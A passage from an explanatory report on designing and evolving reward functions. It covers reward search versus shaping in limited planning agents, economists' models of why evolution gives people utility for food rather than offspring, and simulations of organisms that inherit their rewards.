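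Shaping works much better when the worm is visible and planning depth is the only limit. Shaping rewards cancel along the way and all plans start from the same state, so shaping in effect adds a score, based on Φ, for the state where each plan ends. Chess programs score positions in the same way. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, prove that shaping and this kind of scoring are equivalent. If Φ equals the true value of each state, the score fully makes up for the missing part of the plan, and no other reward can do better. An ideal shaping reward would therefore have done at least as well as the recency reward in the planning-depth experiment. However, a designer would need to have already solved the problem to know the true values.

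Most practical planners also make errors within the plan, because they sample only a few of the possible futures. Shaping cannot target these errors, since it gives the same total to any two paths with the same length, start and end, whereas a general reward can penalise one path and not the other. Sorg and colleagues used gradient methods to tune both kinds of reward in random five-by-five mazes with eight pits. The general rewards led to near-optimal behaviour at every planning depth they tried. Shaping did worse, and became less effective as the plans grew longer.

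A reward function found by search can reverse the designer's preferences. Sorg built a world for a Q-learner in which a fish is worth 1 to the designer and a worm 0.04, but the agent can catch a fish only by carrying an uneaten worm to it. Learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward function is positive for eating worms and negative for eating fish, because the agent would have too little time left to benefit from fishing. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the signs are reversed. A shaping reward, by contrast, would leave fishing as the best long-run policy.

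### Is it better to improve the agent?

A designer can also deal with an agent's limits by improving the agent and leaving the reward alone. This works in the foraging world, where an agent that plans eight steps ahead needs no special reward. When the worm is hidden, an agent that tracks where the worm could be eats about 50% more than one with the best reward found. But better agents require more computing. With five actions to choose from, planning two steps deeper multiplies the number of action sequences by 25.

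Searching for a reward also requires computing, which the 2010 comparisons do not count. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) therefore distinguish two claims in *Strong Mitigation*. Weak mitigation means that some reward makes the limited agent do better than the objective-based reward does, however hard that reward is to find. Strong mitigation means that an agent that uses part of its computing to find a reward does better than one that uses the same total amount only to plan or learn with the objective-based reward.

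A test for strong mitigation used agents with two parts. One part plans under the current reward, and the other keeps changing that reward according to how much objective-based reward the agent collects. The test compared these agents with conventional ones in a slightly larger foraging world, measuring processor time per decision. Below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, a shallower planner that also searched for its reward did better than the conventional agent. Above that, the conventional agent did better, and it acted optimally at a planning depth of 11.

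The comparison favours reward search somewhat, because the candidate rewards could include the distance to the food, which the conventional agent did not have. But Bratman and colleagues found a similar pattern without this extra information, using a planner that samples possible futures. When they gave the planner a correct model of the world, reward search helped if the agent had less than about 8 milliseconds per decision. When the agent had to learn the model, reward search did better at every time limit they tested, partly because rewards for exploring also improved the model.

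They also found that searching for a reward strongly mitigated agents' planning limits in the board game Othello, which has roughly 10²⁸ positions. At the same planning settings, the reward search could nearly double the time per move, but the agents that used it still played better when both kinds of agent had equal time. Their advantage may not come only from changing the reward, because they could learn which squares were worth holding from 30,000 games against the same opponent, while the conventional agents planned each move without learning from earlier games. A fairer comparison would use conventional agents that also learned from those games, for example by improving how they scored positions.

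Changing the reward can also help more than improving the agent in other ways. In Acrobot, a standard test in which a program swings up a two-link arm, Sorg and colleagues varied how finely a Q-learner divided the possible positions and speeds. Adding a reward for the height of the arm's tip helped at every resolution but the coarsest, and from many starting points it helped more than further adjusting the resolution.

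The objection also has a more theoretical form. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defines the ideal agent as the best program a given machine can run. That program need not maximise any reward, and by definition no reward-driven program on the same machine can beat it. Sorg replies that choosing a reward is just as general, because a reward of 0 for the action the designer wants and −1 for every other action can make a planner follow any policy. But a designer who writes such a reward has already worked out the policy, and the machine still has to store and compute it. Sorg acknowledges that he did not count the computation the reward function itself requires.

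His more practical argument is that a reward can leave the details to the agent. The same penalty for prediction errors led to different detours in the Dark Room and the Windy world, because the agent planned each route with a model it had learned in that world. A fixed list of actions would not have adapted.

The computation a search requires also matters less the longer the reward stays in use. Bratman and colleagues note that even weak mitigation can be worthwhile if a designer finds a good reward once and uses it for a long time. Animals likewise inherit the results of a search that ran over many earlier lifetimes. Sorg says his work was influenced by a parallel argument about natural selection by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels.

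## Natural selection: why people want food and not only offspring

Natural selection resembles an outer loop that optimises for number of descendants. Inherited traits that lead to more surviving offspring become more common. Yet people want food, sex, warmth and status for their own sake, not only as means to having offspring. They enjoy meals that make no difference to how many children they have, and many have fewer children in order to have more of other things.

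Several economists have tried to explain why people want food and not only offspring. They call what a person tries to maximise "utility", which plays the same role as the reward in the earlier simulations. In most of their models, though, people form beliefs about what each action will lead to and choose the one with the highest expected utility, instead of learning by trial and error.

These economists often compare nature to the owner of a firm, who knows less about the daily business than the manager and therefore sets incentives instead of giving orders. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, credits the comparison to Kenneth Binmore. It is shorthand for a process without a designer, which Robson and Samuelson (2011) describe in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*. People inherit their utility functions, and the function that leads to the most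 offspring on average eventually dominates the population.

### Why people do not simply inherit the right actions

Robson and Samuelson argue that selection shapes wants rather than shaping behaviour directly because the right behaviour changes too fast for mutation and selection to keep pace. Gaining status, for example, may mean clearing fields in one period and learning a programming language in another. An inherited reward for relieving hunger can, without changing, lead someone to buy breakfast at a drive-through, which no inherited rule for behaviour could cover.

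Rewards are also more compact than rules. Robson imagines a person who must choose between two foods at a time. With 100 foods, a list of the correct choice for every pair needs 4,950 entries. Giving each food a utility needs only 100 entries, although the person then has to compare two utilities before each choice.

Both arguments explain why people have rewards at all, but not why they have a reward for food, since a reward for offspring alone would be just as flexible and even more compact.

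### Too few offspring to learn from

Robson's explanation is that people have too few children to learn which diets lead to more of them. Someone who judged diets this way would have only a handful of observations in a lifetime, and chance would often make the worse diet look better.

*Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) gives a small example. Option A produces one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3. Option B produces one with probability 2/3 and two with probability 1/3. An individual tries each option once, then commits to the one that produced more offspring, or tosses a coin if they tied. A produces more with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the two tie with probability 4/9, so the individual commits to A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3 and to B, the worse option, with probability 1/3.

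An individual born with a preference for A never makes this mistake. It has 5/3 offspring on average, while the experimenter has 2/3 × 5/3 + 1/3 × 4/3 = 14/9, not counting the trials themselves. The difference is only about 7% per generation, but if the two types started out equal in number, the first would be almost twice as numerous as the second after ten generations. The inherited preference in effect reflects the experience of many ancestors.

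Consumption gives much more frequent feedback than offspring do. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) models an individual who repeatedly chooses between two gambles with unknown odds, a problem known as a two-armed bandit. Each gamble yields varying amounts of consumption, and each rate of consumption brings a certain expected rate of offspring. Robson shows that if the individual's utility from consumption matches that rate of offspring, a simple rule of thumb is enough to do as well as possible over many repetitions, without any beliefs about the probabilities. He also proves a converse, that any rule that does this well whatever the odds must behave as if it contained that same utility function.

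This is the same difficulty as with rewards that only mark a finished task. The difficulty explains well why people have rewards that arrive often, such as the taste of food. It explains less well why some of these rewards are much stronger than others, or why a person who already understands what food is for still craves it.

### A reward that corrects a misjudgement

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, model people who understand the world imperfectly. Each person faces a single choice, to accept or reject an option such as a chance to eat. Accepting leads to success with probability p, and rejecting leads to success with probability q. Success might mean surviving long enough to reproduce. Both probabilities can vary between occasions, so no single action is always right.

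The person does not observe p and q directly, but sees a signal about each, s_p and s_q. These signals could be signs of how dangerous the hunt will be, or of how long the stored food will last. The person turns each signal into an estimate using a rule φ, which gives a higher estimate for a higher signal. Crucially, the person must use the same rule for both signals, even if one is reliable and the other worthless.

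Success is worth 1 to the person and failure 0. The act of accepting can carry a utility of its own, y, whatever happens afterwards. If y is 0, the person eats only because eating helps with survival. If y is positive, the person also likes eating. Let δ be the estimated advantage of accepting, φ(s_p) − φ(s_q), and let Δ be the true advantage, p − q. The person then accepts whenever

y + δ > 0

In the report's terms, y = 0 is the objective-based reward and any other y adds a proxy. Proposition 1 of the paper says that the best y satisfies

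𝔼[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

The expression on the left is the average true advantage of accepting, over all the occasions on which the person is exactly undecided. If that average is positive, people who like the act slightly more will accept in some of these cases and succeed more often, so selection favours a higher y. If it is negative, selection favours a lower one. Only at zero does neither change help. It follows that y = 0 is best only if the person is right, on average, at the point of indifference. (The proof assumes that the true advantage never falls, on average, as the estimated advantage rises.)

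Samuelson and Swinkels illustrate this with a case in which p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the person observes it exactly. The chance of success from rejecting is always 1/3, but the signal about it is pure noise, spread evenly from 0 to 1. The person treats each signal as the actual chance of success, so φ(s) = s.

With y = 0, the person is undecided when the observed p happens to equal the noisy signal. Across all such occasions p averages 1/2, which is well above 1/3, so accepting would have been better by 1/6. More generally, when the person estimates the advantage of accepting at t, the true p averages (1 + t)/2, and therefore

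𝔼[Δ | δ = t] = (1 + t)/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 + t/2

This is zero at t = −1/3, so the best y is 1/3. A person with this taste for the act accepts unless rejecting looks better by 1/3 or more.

The set-up also determines how often each kind of person succeeds. With y = 0, the person accepts with probability p, because that is the chance that the noisy signal falls below p. The success rate is then the average of p × p + (1 − p) × 1/3, which is 1/3 + 1/6, or one half. The same calculation for other values of y gives:

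| How the person decides | Success rate |
|---|---|
| y = 0, no taste for the act | 50.0% |
| y = 1/3, the best taste | 52.5% |
| y = 2/3, a stronger taste | 51.2% |
| y = 1 or more, always accepts | 50.0% |
| Accepts exactly when p is above 1/3 | 55.6% |

With the best y, the person recovers a little under half of what they lose by trusting the noise. As with the thirst penalty in Hungry-Thirsty, a stronger craving is not always better, and one strong enough to decide every case brings the person back to 50%.

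In this example, selection cannot get better decisions by improving the beliefs instead, as long as one rule has to serve for both signals. With y = 0, the person accepts when φ(s_p) is greater than φ(s_q). For any increasing φ, this happens exactly when s_p is greater than s_q, so the choice of φ does not affect decisions. A person who could ignore the noisy signal and trust the other would reach 55.6% with no taste for the act, but this would require separate knowledge about each kind of evidence.

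Samuelson and Swinkels defend the single rule as a simplification of a real limit. Mutation can easily make someone like carrots a little more or less, and those with the most beneficial taste leave more offspring. Building a brain with inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would require far more than such a small change. They note that even our rudimentary understanding of nutrition takes thousands of pages to write down. This argument seems convincing for diet, but the strict version, with one rule for all evidence, is clearly too strong, as they admit.

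### The size of a reward

In this model, a reward makes up only for the part of an action's value that the person fails to see, so the most useful actions don't necessarily carry the largest rewards. Someone who enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate reward for courtship, however important courtship is for reproduction.

Even the average error is a poor guide to the best y, because only the close decisions matter. Suppose that when a person estimates the advantage of accepting at δ, the true advantage is 0.1 + 0.5δ on average. An estimate of 0.8 is then too high, since the true average is 0.5, and an estimate of −0.1 is too low, since the true average is 0.05. If most estimates are like the first, the person overrates the act on average, but the best y is still positive, at 0.2, because the person underrates the act when the decision is close.

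The less informative a person's estimate is, the stronger the best reward becomes. If the 0.5 in this example fell to 0.1, the best y would rise from 0.2 to 1. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest blinking as an extreme case. People can hold their eyes open for a few seconds, but the urge to blink soon overrides any reason not to, presumably because such reasons were rarely good.

The errors may also differ between settings, in which case no single reward for eating is right in all of them. A hunter may have good evidence that today's hunt is too dangerous. The same person, looking at a cooked steak, has much worse evidence that eating it is unnecessary, since a famine may follow many years of plenty. Samuelson and Swinkels show that selection can then favour a reward that depends on what the person turns down. In one of their numerical examples, accepting an option always gives a utility of 1/8,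 and turning it down when it is in plain sight gives −1/4. The incentive to eat is therefore 1/8 when food is out of sight and 3/8 when it is on the table.

This would explain why people put the cashews away before dinner, and why a dieter might avoid a steakhouse even when certain of ordering the salad, since the food they don't eat makes the evening worse. The pattern does not always hold. Samuelson and Swinkels construct another case in which the push is stronger where the information is better.

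They make a similar point about fear of dangers that give no warning. Suppose a snake-infested swamp kills one visitor in 1,000 and shows the rest no sign of danger, while a poisonous mushroom kills two eaters in 1,000 and makes all the others ill. The mushroom is deadlier on any one occasion, but someone who wrongly believes it is safe will almost always fall ill, survive and stop eating it, so their total risk is about 0.2%. Someone who wrongly trusts the swamp learns nothing from each safe crossing and has a 63% chance of dying within 1,000 crossings. An inborn fear is more useful in the swamp because experience cannot correct the mistake in time.

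### Information that individuals lack

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, reach a similar conclusion even though the people in their model interpret all their evidence correctly and only lack some relevant information.

Fitness F depends on an action x and an unknown state of the world σ. Two signals carry information about σ. The signal s represents what has stayed the same over evolutionary time, such as the value of fatty food as a source of energy, and t represents local conditions, such as the position and strength of prey. The individual sees only t. Selection has had a very long time to adjust people's wants to s, but no chance to respond to each new t.

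Rayo and Robson consider four possible arrangements. If people knew both s and t, fitness alone would be the perfect utility function. But nobody is born knowing, for example, that parents' immune compatibility affects a child's health. Instead, compatible mates apparently smell good. A utility function that responded to every possible t could also work, by rewarding the one right action in each situation, but it would make people automata with an immense list of instructions. That leaves the arrangement they consider realistic, in which people do not know s and their utility does not depend on t.

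Their theorem says that this arrangement can still produce the best action for every combination of s and t, with a utility function of the form

U = F(x, σ) + α(x, s)

The second term, α, is a reward for the action itself. For a single kind of action, the construction starts with any amount z and finds the local signal for which z would be the right choice given all the information. Someone who sees that signal but does not know s will usually misjudge z. For example, they might expect that going slightly beyond z would raise fitness at a rate of 0.2. Setting the slope of α at z to −0.2 cancels this error, so the person stops at z. Repeating this for every z gives all of α.

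The proof requires each action to have diminishing returns and higher signals to indicate higher states, in which doing more is worth more. If there are several actions, doing more of one must not make another less worthwhile. Rayo and Robson show that, under the same conditions, fitness alone is almost never the best utility function.

Their simplest example makes the size of the extra reward explicit. Fitness is −(x − σ)², so the best action is to match the state exactly, and both signals equal the state plus random error. Let λ be the share of the total precision that belongs to s. The best choice given both signals is λs + (1 − λ)t, and a person who sees only t will make it if

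U = F − [λ/(1 − λ)] (x − s)²

As an invented example, let x be the number of kilograms of fat someone puts on before winter. The evolutionary past suggests 10, and the person's own reading of the season suggests 4. The first source is three times as precise as the second, so λ is 3/4 and the best choice is 8.5. Someone who cared only about fitness would stop at 4, because the local evidence supports that amount. The extra term, which has a weight of 3, raises the choice to 8.5, although the person never knows why that amount feels right.

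The weight given to an inherited feeling depends on how precise it is relative to local judgement, not on how much is at stake. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island, where polar bears frighten people more than rivers do, although rivers are the greater danger over the whole trip. People seldom have a good reason to approach a bear, so local judgement adds little to the inherited fear. They often do have good reasons to cross a river, and the decision depends on the particular river. This example is only an anecdote, but it matches what Samuelson and Swinkels say about snakes.

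The 2012 paper was a preliminary draft. Rayo and Robson state the conclusion more sharply in a later version of *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (2013, revised 2014). They argue that how strongly a person wants something depends on how ignorant that person is of its importance, and they reject the common view that people want things in proportion to what those things contribute to fitness.

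The two models differ in how much a reward can correct. In the example from Samuelson and Swinkels, the best taste for eating raises success to 52.5%, short of 55.6%, because it adds the same incentive to eat whether the noisy signal is high or low. In Rayo and Robson's theorem, the reward can correct the whole loss, because the missing information is fixed and the reward can take a different value for every possible action. Real drives probably fall short of this. The theorem lets α take whatever shape is needed, so it shows what a reward could achieve but is little evidence of how precisely human appetites are tuned.

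Neither model requires a conscious wish for children. Fitness appears as a term in Rayo and Robson's formula, but they point out that it depends on the action and the state, so the same utility could be written in terms of those alone. In both models, the desire for food is part of the utility function, so a person who has it is better off, by that standard, with more food and slightly fewer expected offspring. Neither model implies that food is a substitute for offspring that people would abandon if they understood biology better.

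### When conditions change

An inherited reward fits the conditions in which it evolved. In the example of winter fat, suppose that food is now plentiful all year and that the person's estimate of 4 kilograms is exactly right. The person still chooses 8.5 kilograms, because the pull towards 10 is part of the utility function. Making the person certain that 4 is right would not change the choice, because the estimate and the pull would stay the same. Ancestors with such reliable knowledge would have evolved a weaker pull, but selection takes many generations to weaken it.

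Samuelson and Swinkels use nearly the same example. They think people can reasonably resist the urge to put on 20 pounds before winter, because the odds of starvation have changed. When nothing suggests such a change, they recommend treating a strong feeling as evidence. For example, unease about a business deal may reflect a long history in which judging whom to trust was vital, and some foods that pregnant women come to dislike contain toxins that can reach the fetus.

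Contraception separates a reward from its original effect more completely than plentiful food does, because it prevents offspring but leaves the pleasure of sex intact. In the past, people who desired sex and had some care for the resulting children would have produced descendants without wanting a large family, so there would have been little selection for wanting one. Rayo and Robson accept that the mechanism they describe may no longer be optimal in these conditions, and call the resulting utility functions a legacy of the past.

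### Falling birth rates

Falling birth rates are evidence that people do not maximise descendants. According to Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the “replacement level”?*, the world average has fallen from almost five children per woman in 1950 to 2.2, and South Korea's rate is 0.8. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. In *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, Aris (2026) reports a newer analysis by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick that puts the world average below that level.

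Most of the fall in human birth rates happened while people were getting richer, whereas other animals generally reproduce more when they have more resources. Rayo and Robson take this as a sign that people readily give up expected offspring for other kinds of consumption, which is one of several explanations.

Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, groups the evolutionary explanations into three approaches. The first, mismatch, holds that people evolved to seek sex and status rather than a particular family size, and that modern conditions have broken the link between these drives and reproduction. This approach includes the informational models. The second holds that people weigh the costs and benefits of children fairly well, and that a modern economy rewards parents for having few children and investing heavily in each. The third, cultural evolution, holds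 that people copy the habits of those around them, especially high-status people, who may have reached their position partly by having small families.

Mismatch cannot easily explain when fertility began to fall if it relies on contraceptive technology alone. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, a study of Finland, dates the start of the decline in most European countries to the second half of the nineteenth century, long before the contraceptive pill. Couples must have limited their families by other means, which suggests that they wanted fewer children and were not merely failing to have them. Colleran notes that almost nobody has developed the mismatch approach into a theory of falling fertility. Rayo and Robson's later version is a partial exception because it applies their model to the decline.

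The second approach would remove the puzzle if small families produced more descendants in the long run, for example if parents with two well-educated children had more great-grandchildren than parents with six poor ones. Colleran finds no evidence for this, and reports that modellers have struggled to find conditions in which slow-breeding family lines outlast fast-breeding ones. Falling child mortality can't fully explain the decline either. It gives parents a reason to have fewer births, since more of their children survive, but at a birth rate of 0.8 they also have fewer surviving children.

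If investment doesn't lead to more descendants, the second approach begins to resemble the first. Parents still invest in education and wealth because doing so used to lead to more surviving offspring. Colleran says that some of the investment theories rely partly on this logic. *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* describes one version, in which people evolved to care about status because status once went with having children who survived. Status is then a proxy reward, and pursuing it can take up the time and money that children would have needed.

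Unlike the economists' models, cultural evolution can explain why fertility fell in one region before another of similar wealth, and why small families spread so quickly once they had become normal. In this account, the rewards may stay the same while the examples that people copy change. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position*, a study of a group of Chilean women, treats mortality, economic and cultural explanations as complementary, which seems the most sensible view.

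Economists often do not need evolutionary theory to explain current birth rates. Phillip Levine, quoted in Black Enterprise's *U.S. Fertility Rates Hit Record Low In 2025* (2026), points to better and more demanding jobs, more ways to spend free time, and more intensive parenting. With each of these changes, having children means giving up more of the other things people want. The informational models explain why people want those other things for their own sake. They do not explain why birth rates fell when they did, and the decline would look much the same if these wants had come from Robson's small samples rather than from misjudgement or missing information.

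### What the models leave out

None of these models follows evolution as it happens. Rayo and Robson say this and assume that selection has already arrived at the best utility function. Samuelson and Swinkels go slightly further. The success rate in their model has a single peak as y varies, so small mutations that make people like steak a little more or less would be enough to reach it. With many drives that affect one another, there may be several peaks, and selection can settle on a low one.

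The shortcut also requires, according to Robson and Samuelson, that utility functions are heritable, that mutation supplies a wide enough variety of them, and that how well one does is independent of how common it is. The last condition is reasonable for a taste for fat but doubtful for a desire for status, because the benefit of striving for a high position depends on how hard everyone else strives.

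Another simplification is that utility can be as large or as finely graded as necessary. Robson and Samuelson argue that it has to fit within the limits of brain chemistry, and that people confuse options whose utilities are close. The best utility function then rises steeply in the range where decisions usually fall, and this steep range moves as circumstances change. People must not foresee the change in their utility, or it would distort their earlier choices. This could be why many people expect to be happier in California, although those who live there are no happier than anyone else.

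Samuelson and Swinkels take a person's way of forming beliefs as given and ask which rewards would correct it. Robson argues that rewards came first, since the brain's reward centres are in much older structures than those that handle reasoning. If he is right, rewards guided animals long before there were any beliefs to correct, and the need to correct beliefs explains why rewards survived the growth of intelligence, not why they first appeared.

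Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, base a criticism on this order. They accept that rewards fill the gap between what people predict and what is true, but reject what they take to be the economists' conclusion that rewards are unrelated to how much an action contributes to fitness. On their view, animals without foresight would have died out unless they enjoyed what was good for them, and later improvements in prediction had no opportunity to undo that link. They also object that the model leaves out memory and counts only an individual's own offspring, although selection also acts through relatives who share genes.

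The last two objections are fair. The main one overstates the disagreement, at least with Samuelson and Swinkels. They write that actions of great value will tend to carry large utilities, but argue that the relationship is loose and can fail.

Korb and Brumley tested their claim in a simulated population in which individuals inherited a value of y and their choices affected how many offspring they had. Depending on the probabilities set for the simulation, individuals with a higher y had slightly more offspring, slightly fewer, or about the same number. The correlation between y and number of offspring was at most about 0.013 in either direction. The simulation kept p and q fixed throughout each run. Samuelson and Swinkels had already noted that the problem becomes trivial in that case, because selection can reward whichever action is always better.

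## Simulated organisms that inherit their rewards

Simulations of artificial organisms follow evolution as it happens, unlike the economists' models. In the simplest version, organisms inherit rewards from their parents with small random changes, learn from those rewards, and have offspring if they live long enough. Rewards that help organisms reproduce become more common, so no researcher has to score the candidates.

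### An inherited sense of good and bad

*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes an influential early example. Its simulated organisms live on a grid with walls, plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to shelter in. Each organism's energy and health determine whether it reproduces or dies, so birth and death rates result from what the organisms do and are not set by the program.

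Every organism has two small neural networks. The action network turns what the organism senses into a move, and the evaluation network turns it into a number representing how good the situation is. An organism inherits the weights (connection strengths) of both networks. The evaluation weights stay fixed for life, while the action weights are a starting point for learning. The organism becomes more likely to repeat a move in similar situations if the evaluation rises afterwards, and less likely if it falls.

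The change in evaluation therefore serves as the reward. It has the same form as a shaping reward with γ set to 1, except that it does not supplement another reward.

Ackley and Littman compared populations that had both learning and evolution with populations that had only one of them. They also tested organisms with fixed random weights and organisms that moved at random. Populations with both lasted longest, which supported the hypothesis that learning and evolution help each other. But Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the original study gave no statistical tests and left out the learning rates and the code. They rebuilt the world, filling in the missing details themselves, and ran each kind of population 4,000 times. A run ended when every agent was dead or after 2,000 steps.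 The average survival times, in steps, were:

| | Without evolution | With evolution |
|---|---|---|
| **Without learning** | 905 | 837 |
| **With learning** | 1,015 | 1,075 |

Evolution added about 61 steps for agents that learned and took away about 69 for agents that did not. This fits the original hypothesis, though the gain is small. Oddly, evolution alone did worse than moving at random, which gave 864 steps. This may be because the runs were short. An agent with full energy can move for about 333 steps before it starves, so a run of 2,000 steps gives selection little time to remove harmful mutations.

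The design of the agents mattered more than whether they evolved. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced each neural network with two adjustable if-then rules. These agents lasted 1,277 steps with learning and evolution and 1,149 with learning alone, both longer than any of the agents with neural networks.

### How good instincts can hide a bad reward

Runs of 2,000 steps are too short to show the long-term changes that interested Ackley and Littman. They studied one population that survived for a long time and then died out. They attribute its long survival partly to the Baldwin effect and its extinction partly to a process they call shielding.

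In the Baldwin effect, a behaviour that organisms first have to learn becomes innate over many generations. Suppose that organisms inherit an evaluation network that rates being near plants highly, so they learn to approach plants. Some starve before they learn. An organism whose mutations make it approach plants from birth avoids this delay and tends to have more offspring. Nothing an organism learns passes into its genes, but learning keeps the population alive long enough for such mutations to appear and spread.

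Once organisms approach plants from birth, they no longer depend on the evaluation network to teach them to do so. A mutation that makes the network indifferent to plants then does little harm, so selection does not remove it, and such mutations can build up. This effect is called shielding, because the good inherited behaviour shields the bad evaluation from selection. It can still harm the organisms, because they continue to learn. An evaluation that has come to rate plants as bad would gradually teach them to avoid food, and an indifferent one could not help them if conditions changed and they had to learn again.

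If agents in a reward search inherit behaviour as well as rewards, a successful agent's reward function may be useless or even harmful by itself, because the inherited behaviour can produce a high score despite a poor reward. Singh and colleagues avoided this problem by starting each agent with fresh value estimates.

### Evaluations that are wrong in useful ways

In Ackley and Littman's world, the evaluation network received the organism's health and energy as inputs, the two quantities that determined which organisms died and which reproduced. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) asked whether useful evaluations could evolve without such a strong hint.

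Batali and Grundy built three worlds, each with 16 numbered states and four actions. Entering a state changes an agent's fitness by −1, 0 or +1. The agent senses only the state's number, written as four binary digits, and not the change in fitness. Unlike Ackley and Littman, Batali and Grundy used an explicit fitness score to select agents. After each of 60 agents had lived in the world, they filled most of the next generation with mutated copies of agents chosen in proportion to their average fitness.

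Learning reliably helped in only one world, small-world. After 200 generations there, agents without learning had an average fitness of 0.44. Agents with two networks like Ackley and Littman's reached 0.58 when they met each state 100 times, and 0.63 when they met it 500 times. Batali and Grundy explain that learning splits the problem in two, so that evolution finds out which states are good and each agent finds out which actions lead to them. In small-world, both parts are easy compared with the whole problem. In the other two worlds they are not, so an inherited reward helps less.

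The Baldwin effect also appeared in small-world. In one run, newborn agents in generation 400 performed better than agents in generation 20 had after 100 rounds of learning. Batali and Grundy also gave newborn agents random starting behaviour, so that they could inherit only their evaluations. In one of two designs, the evaluations then matched fitness more closely than when agents could also inherit behaviour. One would expect this result from shielding, in which good instincts weaken selection on the reward. In the other design, inheriting behaviour made little difference to how closely evaluations matched fitness.

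Even in small-world, the correlation between an agent's evaluations and the true fitness values rose only to about 0.7. Some of the errors improved behaviour. From state 12, two of the four actions lead to state 13, which is harmful. The other two lead to states 14 and 15, which are neutral. One evolved agent's evaluation network gave these values, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| State reached from state 12 | Effect on fitness | Evaluation |
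|---|---|---|
| 13 | −1 | 0.005 |
| 14 | 0 | 0.745 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.000 |

The learning rule counts any evaluation above 0.5 as a success and any other as a failure. At birth, the agent tended to choose an action that led to the harmful state 13. Its evaluation network wrongly rated the neutral state 14 above 0.5, so the agent learned to go there instead. This error made up for the rule having only two outcomes. A network that rated only the beneficial states above 0.5 would have counted all four actions as failures, and the agent would have had no reason to prefer a neutral state to a harmful one.

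The agent's overrating of three neutral states was probably not an accident, because an evolved agent that learned in a different way overrated the same three. Batali and Grundy suggest that such errors also help by drawing agents to a few states, which they then learn more about.

In a third design, the agent predicts which state each action will lead to and chooses the action whose predicted state it rates highest. One evolved agent had an inherited bias towards predicting only states 8 to 15. This does little harm in small-world, since states eight apart have the same effect on fitness. The agent's evaluation network rated states 8 and 12 highest and states 0 and 4 close to zero, although all four are equally good. An agent that predicted accurately would therefore miss half of the good states if it used the same evaluation network. Batali and Grundy found that predictions in this design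 became less accurate over the generations even as fitness rose, because selection favoured pairs of networks whose errors offset each other.

These worlds are tiny and completely predictable, and Batali and Grundy call their general conclusions provisional. But the results show that an evolved reward can fit one learner's quirks so closely that it poorly describes what is good for that learner.

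### Rewards for food and movement

*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) simulates a more physical world without an explicit fitness score. Its agents are discs that push themselves around a walled area and eat food by touching it with their front side. Eating adds energy, while moving and staying alive use it, so an agent has to eat at least once every 500 to 1,000 steps to maintain its energy level. At every step, an agent may die or have a child. The probability of dying rises with age and falls with energy, and the probability of having a child rises with energy. The child receives 40% of its parent's energy.

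The reward at each step is

r = w_food × (food eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (strength of movement)

An agent inherits the two weights from its single parent, with random changes that are usually small but occasionally large. The weights start close to zero, must stay between −10 and 10, and do not change during an agent's life. Each newborn starts with a random policy and learns by proximal policy optimisation, a common method that improves the policy in small steps. Agents therefore inherit no behaviour that could compensate for a bad reward.

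Kanagawa and Doya ran this world five times for about ten million steps each, or 300 to 400 generations. In all five runs, nearly all agents evolved a positive reward for food, usually with a weight above 4. Mutation alone would have spread the weights in every direction, so selection must have produced this result. Agents that were rewarded for food lived longer and had more children, although neither the reward nor the selection process contains a term that counts descendants.

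The reward for movement was less predictable. In three runs it became slightly negative, which discourages agents from wasting energy, as tiredness presumably does in animals. In the other two it became strongly positive, which makes agents too active. Kanagawa and Doya guess that a liking for movement helps young agents because it gives them something to learn from before they find any food. Later, it may interfere with efficient feeding. A reward that changed with age might avoid this conflict, but in this simulation each agent's weight is fixed for life.

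They then changed how much space the food was spread over, and where it appeared:

| World | Average lifetime, steps | Food eaten per 1,000 steps | Reward for food | Reward for movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6,310 | 1.0 | Strongly positive | Slightly negative or strongly positive |
| Larger area | 5,718 | 0.8 | Positive | Either sign, somewhat lower than baseline |
| Smaller area | 120,668 | 4.5 | Slightly positive | No clear direction |
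| Food near the centre | 74,318 | 3.9 | Little change | Little change |
| Food moves from corner to corner | 6,794 | 0.96 | Strongly positive | Mostly negative in all five runs |

The last world is about as hard as the baseline, so scarcity cannot explain why its agents evolved to dislike movement. Kanagawa and Doya argue that moving at random works fairly well when food is scattered evenly, but when the food is in one corner, an agent has to learn where to go, so activity alone is less valuable.

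They conclude from the two easy worlds that plentiful food weakens selection and can stop rewards from evolving. This is plausible, since agents there survive with almost any reward, but the number of generations may also matter. Ten million steps are about 1,600 average lifetimes in the baseline and only about 85 in the smaller area, so evolution had much less opportunity to change the weights there. Comparing the worlds after equal numbers of generations would separate the two explanations.

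In two further experiments, Kanagawa and Doya added a second kind of food with its own reward weight. In one experiment this food contained only a fifth of the normal energy, and in the other it was poisonous and reduced the agent's energy. The reward for normal food again became strongly positive, but the reward for poor food ranged from negative to positive. A dislike of poor food may be useful if it keeps agents searching for better food. The reward for poison was positive in most runs, which is harder to explain as an advantage.

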